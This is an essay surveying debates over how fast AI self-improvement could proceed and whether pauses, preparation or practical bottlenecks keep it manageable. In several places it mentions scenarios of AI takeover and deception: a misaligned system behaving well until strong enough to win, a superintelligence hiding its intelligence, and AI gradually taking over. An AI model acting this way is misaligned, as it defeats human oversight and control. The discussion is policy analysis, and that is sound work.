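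The size of the jump in capabilities after a pause depends on what the pause covers. A ban only on large training runs lets chips and better algorithms accumulate. A ban that also covers chip purchases and capabilities research allows much less build-up, but is harder to enforce. Developers could still scale up in small steps after the pause, although a company that expected its rivals to make the whole jump at once would have little reason to hold back.

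A short pause usually leads to a smaller jump in capabilities when training resumes than a long one does, which favours slowing late. But during a take-off, a month could contain as much research as a year does now. If a company stopped training new models but left its AI researchers working on better algorithms, even a three-month pause could end in a large jump. To avoid this, the company would have to move them to safety research, and Pachocki's point about how closely safety and capabilities are intertwined suggests that the two would be hard to separate.

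Another danger is that only careful developers will pause. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead. This needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. It would probably be short, since he estimates current leads at a few months. In his model, the first 3.6 months of a pause remove about 30% of the risk, so even a small lead could be valuable. To get the following year's gains, the leader would need its rivals to pause too. Leads may also run out sooner in a take-off. If rivals start improving twice as fast, they can close a three-month gap in six weeks.

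Governments could impose a longer pause, but they might exempt military work, which is less open to scrutiny. An international ban that covered everyone would avoid this, but if it became permanent, development could not continue anywhere. Bostrom suggests a more limited option, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors would check that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

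### What developers say they will do

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe three possible futures in *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026). In the first, which they think is unlikely, the trend stalls, perhaps because good research judgement does not come from more compute and data, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, which they think is probably where things are heading, AI systems do most of the development work, but people still choose the directions and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, the supply of compute largely determines the pace, and people mostly check the work of a "virtual lab".

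They are least certain about alignment in the third future. AI systems might solve the problem themselves, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't. But the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could also compound from one generation to the next until people lost control.

A slowdown would probably be easier in the second future, where people still approve the work, than in the third, where AI systems review it as well. Human approval slows progress because careful review takes time, and Anthropic has already found that human code review is a bottleneck. Once AI systems do the reviewing, somebody has to stop the work or take away the compute to slow progress. On this account, the transition from the second future to the third is a natural candidate for the decisive stage.

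Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and they expect that Anthropic would do so if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is weaker than the industry-wide pause that Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic was urging. Favaro and Clark warn that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. They think one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which developer was ahead.

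Pachocki's September 2026 essay is more urgent. He writes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes and expects that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, and says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling unilaterally "as needed". Fortune (2026) quotes a companion post in which OpenAI says that people at the company still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems.

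It is less clear whether a developer will want to slow down. Pachocki says that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, although he doesn't claim that accelerating is right for the field as a whole. He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI, for example by securing computer systems and stopping rogue agents. This is a real drawback of pausing, but it depends on what others are doing. During a pause, defenders can use today's best models to fix today's weaknesses. They need smarter models mainly if others keep building smarter attackers, which is another reason to want rivals to pause together.

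Both companies also have a commercial interest in how a slowdown works. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, when it published Favaro and Clark's essay. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) calls it convenient for a company if its competitors stop developing while it has billions of dollars coming in, because that revenue would continue during a pause. This is a good reason to be careful about who writes the rules, since a pause that froze the current ranking would suit whoever was ahead, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a bad idea. The concern also hardly applies to a leader that pauses alone, because that company would be giving up its advantage. Under its offer, Anthropic wouldn't have to slow down until rivals agreed and there was a way to check on them, so the offer is weak evidence of what the company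 would give up.

Finally, a developer that plans to slow down at the decisive stage has to recognise it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* predicts that self-improving AI will innovate within seconds, which would leave no time to slow down. That is hard to believe while major training runs take months, but a developer could miss the decisive stage even at a slower pace. Amodei, who calls AI at this level a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", said on a podcast that everyone in Washington would know if it existed. Haggstrom replies that a misaligned superintelligence might hide how intelligent it was. A developer could instead choose in advance a warning sign that comes well before that level, and slow down when it appears, whether or not the system seems dangerous. Favaro and Clark themselves write that a credible pause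 must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but neither they nor Pachocki names a trigger.

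## The view that preparation and AI labour can keep the change manageable

If developers miss the decisive stage, or notice it and keep going, everyone else has to cope with the resulting pace. The philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think people could cope much better if they started preparing now. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, their 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, they argue that people should expect serious problems even if alignment succeeds, and need to start on some of them before the take-off. They reject the "all or nothing" view that either alignment fails and people lose control for good, or it succeeds and aligned AI solves every other problem. They would also like a slower take-off, but most of their proposals would help at any speed.

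### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years to 1935. People would have walked on the moon by mid-1929. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test, and the Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have been over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

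If people also thought and acted ten times as fast, the same events would just happen sooner, so the danger comes from whatever doesn't speed up. In another version of the thought experiment, technology develops over the normal hundred years, but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Fixed schedules have a similar effect. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may be because the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If change were ten times faster, as much would happen in those 15 days as now happens in five months.

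They expect such speeds because they expect research effort to grow rapidly. In their model, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort, or almost ten-million-fold in ten years. That is far above the 10,000-fold requirement, but the argument holds only if growth this fast can last a decade and extra thinking can largely make up for a shortage of laboratories.

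### Grand challenges and lock-in

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling would greatly affect how well life goes, now and in the future. AI takeover is one, but many others aren't really about AI, much as most problems of the Industrial Revolution weren't about steam engines.

Some of the challenges are new weapons. For example, a single large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. Others concern power. Even a dictator now depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides, but an automated army and bureaucracy might never do so. Still others are moral questions that nobody knows how to settle. Companies may create vast numbers of digital minds before anyone knows whether they can suffer, and will have commercial reasons to make some seem to have feelings and to train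 others to deny having any.

Many of these challenges are so serious because they could lead to lock-in, where an arrangement of power or values becomes very hard to reverse. People could then no longer correct their mistakes, so the change would not be manageable. In the past, even the most rigid regimes changed as leaders died and supporters lost faith. But AI systems could preserve a regime's values exactly and then enforce them.

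Lock-in can happen without a dictator. Two countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them and be unable to stop the enforcement after both came to regret the treaty. A temporary lead can also become permanent if the leader uses it to take resources. Russia expanded its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons, and it is still powerful largely because of that land. The first country to build industry in space could gain far more, since only about half a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth.

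### What can wait and what cannot

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some of these problems can be left to aligned superintelligence if it would be better than people at solving them. They think a problem can usually wait if capable AI will arrive before the problem does and the best solutions will still be available by then. Even so, early work may be worthwhile if it would bring the AI's help sooner or put it in better hands.

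If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, the search for new drug candidates can wait. An extra year of searching by hand mostly helps patients who need a drug before AI speeds up the search, because AI can soon repeat the work and no opportunity disappears in the meantime. Making clinical trials quicker to set up is a better use of that year, because AI can't do much to shorten the time it takes to see whether a patient recovers.

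An agreement to share power has to be made before anyone reaches superintelligence, because the winner would have nothing to gain from it. The United States and China could each promise that, if they got there first, they would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both have reason to agree while neither knows who will win, since most people would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) made the same argument about individuals in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. Most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of having none.

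The opportunity for a deal shrinks gradually as one side pulls ahead. Suppose the winner of the race takes everything, and a country values a share s of the world's resources at √s, so each extra bit is worth less than the last. A country with probability p of winning then prefers any guaranteed share larger than p² to racing. If the odds are even, each side will accept a quarter, which leaves half of the total to bargain over. If the leader has an 80% chance, it will insist on 64%, its rival will settle for 4%, and 32% is left. At 99%, only about 2% is left. In general, the share left is 2p(1 − p), which falls to zero as the winner becomes certain.

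The harder problem is making the winner keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede this is very hard and suggest that AI could help make the commitments binding. But AI good enough to do that might not exist until it was fairly clear who was winning, and by then there would be little left to bargain over. If so, the two countries would have to rely on ordinary inspectors and institutions, or accept a promise they couldn't enforce.

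The same test favours acting early to prevent a seizure of power within a country. People could use AI of only intermediate ability to take over a government. Nobody else could then use superintelligence to reverse the takeover, because the people who had seized power would control it. Almost all Americans might now agree that no small group should be able to do this, but people will resist limits on it once they know they stand to gain.

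Other measures take a long time. Voters and company boards choose leaders years in advance, so many of the people in charge during a take-off may already hold their jobs when it begins. Early rules can also last, as with the most recent major treaty on outer space, which has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

### What AI labour could do

AI systems could also help with preparation. If one company could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimated, assigning 1% of them to safety would give it the equivalent of 200,000 safety researchers. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that people should start building the tools needed to use such labour well.

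The most direct use of AI labour is safety research. AI systems have already beaten human researchers on one safety problem, and if they could do most of the work, alignment might mainly need enough compute to keep up with capabilities. Governments could also use AI forecasting systems with good track records to prepare for coming changes, and rivals that trusted the same forecasts would have less to disagree about.

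MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two AI negotiators that, unlike human diplomats, could tell each other their governments' secrets, work out the best deal, report only the deal and forget everything else. An AI arms inspector could similarly check a secret site and reveal only whether it complied with a treaty.

AI advisers could help governments foresee the effects of a policy and find mistakes in it. There is some evidence that AI can also correct false beliefs. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But people could use the same persuasive ability to spread false beliefs. An AI adviser might also flatter a politician or help with a power grab. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want developers to decide in advance how a system should behave when, for example, a president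 gives it an order that may violate the constitution.

All of this requires AI systems that people can trust with important work. If Yudkowsky is right that a misaligned system would behave well until it was strong enough to win, treaty inspection and safety research are among the worst jobs to give it. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the risk of AI takeover substantial but mostly leave it to other writers, so their proposals can't replace alignment. People could still get a lot of help from weaker systems whose work they could check.

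### When dangers speed up more than defences

AI will speed up some kinds of work much more than others. Mathematics and software need little besides thinking and computing, whereas drug developers have to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond. A danger can therefore arrive well before the defence against it, even if AI helps with both.

Chan and colleagues' contrast between viruses and vaccines shows how this could happen. Suppose designing a dangerous virus takes ten months, and a vaccine takes two months to design and eight to test, manufacture and deliver. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the virus takes one month, but the vaccine still takes more than eight. New viruses could then appear faster than people could vaccinate against them.

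People can partly avoid this problem with defences that work against many different viruses. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling protective equipment, building systems to detect new pathogens and installing far-UVC light, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air. All of these can begin before anyone identifies the virus. They also involve a lot of physical work that AI can't do much to speed up yet, which is a good reason to start early.

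Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because its progress is harder to measure. An AI researcher can quickly test whether a change makes a model better at coding, but it's much harder to test whether the change makes the model more likely to deceive people in a situation that hasn't happened yet. Safety research might therefore fall behind even if it has as many AI researchers as capabilities research.

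### Changing the order of advances

One response is to help the defences arrive first, as in Bostrom's "differential technological development". Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt are more specific about how to do this. They suggest collecting training data for useful applications, devising ways to measure performance, building software that helps existing models do the job, and persuading companies to set aside compute. They also suggest removing obstacles unrelated to AI, such as awkward interfaces or a lack of buyers.

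The head start doesn't have to be large. If a dangerous capability is 12 months away and the defence against it is 14 months away, speeding up the defence by three months means it arrives first. During a take-off, three months could also make a big difference to how capable the defence is.

In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that speeding up a good technology is usually easier than slowing down a bad one. One group can build a useful tool without anyone's permission, but if one developer gives up a dangerous technology, another may build it anyway. They admit that some useful tools could also speed up AI in general. A negotiation tool probably wouldn't speed it up much, but methods for automating safety research might also help automate capabilities research.

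It's harder to put the defence first when attackers and defenders want the same tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of software that finds security flaws, which can help people fix the flaws or exploit them. A developer can still control who gets such a tool first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) covers several versions of this approach for computer security, from promoting defenders' access to denying access by default.

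Anthropic has tried this on a large scale. In April 2026 it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. It gave early access to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Google rather than releasing the model to the public, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*. The model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview and another Claude model to find and fix 271 bugs for a single release.

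Fixing the flaws then became the main difficulty, as HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* noted. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to help. They also report that the number of flaws disclosed worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. In June, a leading association of security teams had forecast about 66,000 for the year. Checking and fixing flaws still depends so much on people that, according to Help Net Security, a dip in the published numbers often means that someone is ill or on holiday. Anthropic has since begun to shift its support from finding flaws to getting fixes written and installed.

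The industry's customs are also based on human speeds. Researchers normally wait 90 days before they publish a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available. Anthropic explains that this wait is meant to give users time to update. But Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), which summarises research by Google, reports that an AI agent found one flaw that attackers exploited within four days of its disclosure.

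So far, the damage has been much smaller than one might expect from the number of flaws. Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. It counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. That is a serious increase, but the number of flaws disclosed each month more than doubled between January and August. Better record-keeping explains some of the rise in disclosures. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once.

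Computer security should be one of the easier cases because fixes are software too, but Chan and colleagues noted that slow procedures inside organisations might hold defenders back. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, expected the delays to be worst at organisations with outdated software and overstretched staff. Experience in 2026 suggests that a head start helps, but that defenders also need to be able to use what they learn. The same head start would probably help less in biology, where most of the defence is physical.

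### Steering towards jobs

Governments could also favour technologies that help workers over those that replace them. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) model this choice in *Steering Technological Progress* and find that steering does more good where social safety nets work badly. In their model, as technology makes human labour less valuable, the benefits of steering rise at first but fall beyond a certain point, when it becomes better to rely more on redistribution.

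In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek contrasts driverless vehicles, which could eliminate millions of jobs, with AI assistants that guide less-skilled workers through complicated tasks. Governments could encourage the second kind by taxing labour less, and could consider the effect on jobs when funding research. Korinek sees these measures partly as a way to gain time to set up other means of sharing income, such as a universal payment that grows as income from sources other than work grows.

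In a fast take-off, tax changes might not gain much time, because they take a while to affect what companies invent. By then, labour might already have lost so much value that redistribution was the better policy. Income-sharing schemes are probably more important to prepare. Legislatures need time to create them, and people have more reason to agree to them before they know who will own the machines. Growth may also make them much more affordable. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, a payment of $40,000 a year to every person would take only 5% of its output. A government could pass a law now that would start the payments only if growth on that scale occurred.

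### How preparation could fail

Some early work will be wasted. Deep learning made earlier translation software obsolete, and newer AI could do the same to today's tools. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that even a short-lived improvement can matter if it comes at a crucial time. They favour work that will stay useful for longer, such as collecting good data, and work that AI will be slow to automate. Much of the preparation also takes few resources compared with what is at stake. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to home insurance, which people have to buy before they see signs of a fire.

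The wrong preparations could make things worse. Part of the case for acting early is that precedents last, but this is also true of bad ones. Legal rights for AI systems could prevent terrible mistreatment if those systems can suffer, and could give misaligned systems an alternative to seizing power. But they might also make it easier for AI systems to take over gradually. Combining all advanced AI development in one project could reduce the pressure to cut corners, but would give that project's leaders enormous power. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt worry that coordination tools could help a small group keep power, or lead humanity to commit itself to a course before it was wise enough to choose well.

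Temporary or conditional rules would reduce this danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, for instance, that limits on claiming resources in space could take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. But a rule that is easy to change may not survive a take-off. Bostrom and colleagues warn that existing agreements could weaken when conditions change quickly, and that governments might rush through bad regulations or fail to update good ones.

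Preparation also has to cover more as the take-off gets faster. If change happened at ten times the normal speed, a treaty that takes three years to negotiate would be finished after 30 years' worth of change. At a hundred times the normal speed, it would be finished after 300 years' worth, so almost everything important would have to be in place beforehand, including emergency plans and an agreed sign that the take-off had begun. At that speed, this view would differ little in practice from the view that people settle the outcome before the take-off starts.

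Good AI tools won't help if nobody uses them. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper in 2025, civil servants in sensitive areas of the US and British governments couldn't easily use the best publicly available AI models. New purchasing rules and staff training could fix that. It may be harder to get leaders to take advice they don't like. They can already consult impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty or shared politics, and they might choose AI advisers the same way.

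## The view that practical limits will keep the pace manageable

Some researchers doubt that AI research could speed up enough to overwhelm ordinary institutions, as people who worry about a take-off usually assume. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Others think AI could improve very quickly inside computers while the rest of the world changed slowly enough for courts, companies and legislatures to keep up. If so, people could steer AI much as they steered electricity, by fixing problems as they appeared.

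The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they use the same word for technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They reject fast take-off scenarios and expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

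### Modest help before great help

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who defined a slow take-off by how quickly world output doubles, argued in 2018 that progress would be continuous. He reasoned that somebody will probably build AI that makes research twice as fast before anyone builds AI that makes it a hundred times faster, because the weaker system is easier to build and already very useful. He thought that AI able to raise economic growth to about 50% a year would arrive some years before AI able to raise it to 100%. According to the research group AI Impacts, he expected the same pattern at other growth rates, with world output doubling over eight years before it doubled over two.

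An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, which no government could overlook. At that pace, regulators would have time to learn from their early mistakes before the stakes rose further.

Part of the prediction has come true, since AI has noticeably sped up research at Anthropic without setting off an explosion so far. But the early part of a fast take-off could look the same, and smooth progress can still be very fast.

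Gradual progress in AI can also affect the economy abruptly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI initially drives 1% of output and that part quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. Total output then grows by 6% in the first year, 14% in the second, 42% in the third and 113% in the fourth, even though the AI part grows at a constant rate. This take-off is fast by Christiano's test, because output doubles within a single year before it has doubled over any four-year period.

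People may not notice the modest stage. The policy writer Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that AI research could accelerate dramatically while most of the public and most policymakers miss it, and that pundits would then dismiss automated research as another empty promise. A gradual start is therefore most useful to people who can measure what is happening inside AI companies.

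### Amdahl's law

Even if AI became extremely good at most research tasks, the remaining ones could hold everything up. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the same point in 1967 about programs that run on several processors, and it now goes by the name of Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work instant. The other 10 days remain, so the whole project is at most ten times faster, however good the AI becomes at its part. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

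1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If AI does the 90% a hundred times faster, rather than instantly, the project is 9.2 times faster.

In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan estimated that coding and debugging had always been only about a third of software engineering. Most of the job is deciding what to build, and testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. If AI made coding and debugging instant and changed nothing else, the whole job would be only one and a half times as fast.

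AI research may have slow parts too. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested one of them in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly abandoned them because of results from poor or artificial data. They also spent less than half of their budget for running AI models.

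Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Results like these also go out of date quickly. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research is surprisingly similar to mathematics. In mathematics, AI went from unreliable four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Mathematicians can check a proof more easily than researchers can check whether a line of work is promising, so AI's judgement about research may not improve as fast as its mathematics did. But it would be unwise to count on a weakness in the agents of mid-2026 to keep progress slow.

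Amdahl's law is correct, but it offers less protection than it seems to. If AI makes 90% of the work instant, the maximum speed-up is tenfold. At 95% it is twentyfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. A company that steadily automates its last few tasks could therefore see its research accelerate sharply. The law also assumes a fixed list of tasks, but a company in a hurry might drop some of them, such as careful human review.

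Besides, even a tenfold speed-up would fit a century of progress into a decade, the scenario MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. Institutions could fall far behind even if bottlenecks prevented a runaway explosion.

### Waiting for the experiment

Some bottlenecks are physical. A better scientist can choose better experiments but can't make cells grow faster. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Hendrik Luuk, 2026) uses a simulation to explore how much intelligence helps when every idea has to be tested.

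A simulated researcher chooses from a pool of ideas, of which a share r are useful. With probability β, which represents intelligence, the researcher spots the best idea. Otherwise the researcher picks one at random. The chance of picking a useful idea is therefore

β + (1 − β)r

Suppose a tenth of the ideas are useful. An ordinary researcher with a β of 0.1 picks a useful one 19% of the time. A superintelligence with a β of 0.9 does so 91% of the time, which makes it 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as useful ideas become rarer, but can't exceed a factor of nine, the ratio of the two values of β.

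Even a researcher who never chose badly would have to wait for test results. Such a researcher needed 9.4 units of time to make all the available discoveries when each test took one unit, as it might in software, and 902 units when each test took 100, as it might in a laboratory.

Compulsory approvals reduced the advantage of intelligence further. In software, they cut the superintelligence's speed from 8.6 times that of the ordinary researcher to 2.8 times. A month's wait for permission doubles the total time for someone who can do the work in a month, but adds proportionally little for someone who spends most of the year on dead ends. Luuk therefore thinks governments should focus less on how intelligent an AI system is and more on what it can reach. For critical actions, they could require physical keys or the agreement of several people.

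These numbers illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it, since Luuk did not model real AI systems. The ceiling of nine comes from the assumption that an ordinary researcher spots the best idea a tenth of the time. On a problem where people have almost no useful intuition, β would be close to zero for them, and the ceiling could be in the thousands. The simulated researcher also tests one idea at a time, while a real laboratory can run many experiments at once. Still, some waits are hard to avoid, such as Narayanan's example of clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and require thousands of patients.

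Luuk accepts that purely digital work is an exception, because tests there can run at computer speed. An AI system might transfer money or take over cloud accounts before anyone could respond. Computer security is the obvious worry, and in 2026 AI has already quickly found flaws that people then struggled to fix. AI research is also mostly digital, so physical limits would slow AI's achievements in medicine or manufacturing much more than the development of AI itself.

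Practical limits can also slow the response to a danger more than the danger itself, as when a virus spreads faster than a vaccine can be developed. Elections, for instance, come at fixed intervals no matter how much has changed since the last one.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that a new capability changes little until people use it. Companies first have to turn it into products, and customers have to adopt them. Organisations then have to rearrange their work around the technology, which is the slowest stage.

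Narayanan illustrates this with electricity. Factories used to drive all their machines from one huge steam engine, through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing the engine with an electric generator, which did not work well. The big gains came when they realised they could take power wherever they needed it and lay out the whole factory around an assembly line. That took 40 years, partly because it also required new training, ways of hiring and labour laws. Narayanan expects the equivalent change for AI to take decades, and thinks it has hardly begun even in software engineering.

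Unreliability is one reason for the delay. An AI agent that completes 70% of its tasks is very useful if it always succeeds at the same 70%, but much less useful if any task might fail without warning. Narayanan's team found that the reliability of leading models improved by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while their accuracy rose dramatically.

AI researchers have also predicted a long gap between capability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. However, the second date had been 2164 in a survey a year earlier, and such a large shift in one year makes the forecast weak evidence of how long adoption will take.

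If adoption is slow, people have many chances to steer. A hospital can refuse to use a system, for example, or a regulator can insist on more testing. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, conclude that people should worry less about how fast capabilities grow and concentrate on how they are used. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

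This is the argument's weakest point, because slow adoption elsewhere does not slow research inside an AI company. The company can use a new model to help develop the next one without waiting for law firms and hospitals to reorganise. A take-off could be well under way in a few companies before most offices had adopted even a chatbot. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly at all, but the problem remains even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption outside AI companies.

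Kapoor and Narayanan themselves acknowledge that attackers don't need to wait either. Slow adoption may even help attackers, since a hospital that takes years to install better defences is an easier target.

Narayanan has since qualified the claim, saying in his 2026 keynote that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still argued that no achievement in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. That may well be true, but people could lose control of an AI system, or a few people could use one to seize power, long before most workers lost their jobs.

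### The case against central steering

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should invest mainly in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Governments could help schools, hospitals and power grids use AI to find their own security flaws, and pay experts who report flaws elsewhere. They could also screen orders for synthetic biology materials more carefully, which would make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

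Kapoor and Narayanan would add ordinary, gradual regulation, including transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Legal liability already puts some pressure on companies that deploy AI carelessly. Narayanan notes that some companies that rushed to automate their work have faced such liability, for example when an agent deleted important data.

They are much more sceptical of nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has been partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are widely known and rivals can match the best systems within months. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would therefore have to keep adding restrictions. It might start by restricting models that anyone can download,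 then require approval for each new release, and eventually limit where researchers could work.

They fear that these powers would become permanent, because AI won't be the last technology with dangerous uses. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. Nonproliferation also depends on a single barrier, which would fail if a breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train. A society that had relied on it would then have few other defences.

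This is a good case against trying to keep a capability scarce for ever, but a weaker one against delaying it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders more time, and they regard controls on chip exports as a modest measure. They object that restrictions on dangerous capabilities would gain at most a few months, but as Bostrom argues, a few months could be extremely valuable during a take-off.

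Resilience requires many agencies and organisations to work well together, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government isn't known for this. Avoiding central control also wouldn't necessarily keep power dispersed. If one company got far ahead in a take-off, its managers could gain as much power as the officials Kapoor and Narayanan worry about, and voters could not remove them.

Narayanan does now favour limits on research that fully automates AI self-improvement. In a September 2026 note, he called the human bottleneck "a good thing", because people can remain in control as long as they check the work at enough points. Full automation could remove those checks, and he considers it a more important and practical target for regulation than the amount of compute a developer uses. Kapoor had already agreed with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario describes a very rapid take-off,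 that governments should prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement (*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, 2025). Regulators would have to decide how much human checking was enough, and they would need access to the companies' internal research.

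## How fast AI research could accelerate

AI already speeds up AI research, and the dispute is about whether the speed-up would keep growing once AI systems did nearly all of the work. A larger workforce finds ideas faster, but each idea tends to make the next one harder to find. Economists have a standard model of how these two effects compete, and several researchers have recently applied it to AI.

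### The growth equation

Let A be the quality of a company's AI software, in the sense of how many AI researchers it can run on a given set of chips. Let L be the amount of research labour. The model assumes that

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which the software improves, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

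While people do the research, L grows slowly. If AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. The equation then becomes

dA/dt = k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

Each time A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. If λ and β are equal, the effects cancel out and p is 1. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, different values of p lead to very different futures:

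| p | Type of growth | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line | 2 times | 192 years |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.41 times | 8.5 years |
| 1 | Exponential | The same | 4.5 months |
| 1.39 | Hyperbolic | 0.76 times | 12 days |

When p is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. A therefore becomes infinite on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The equation could still describe a take-off well until some limit made it fail.

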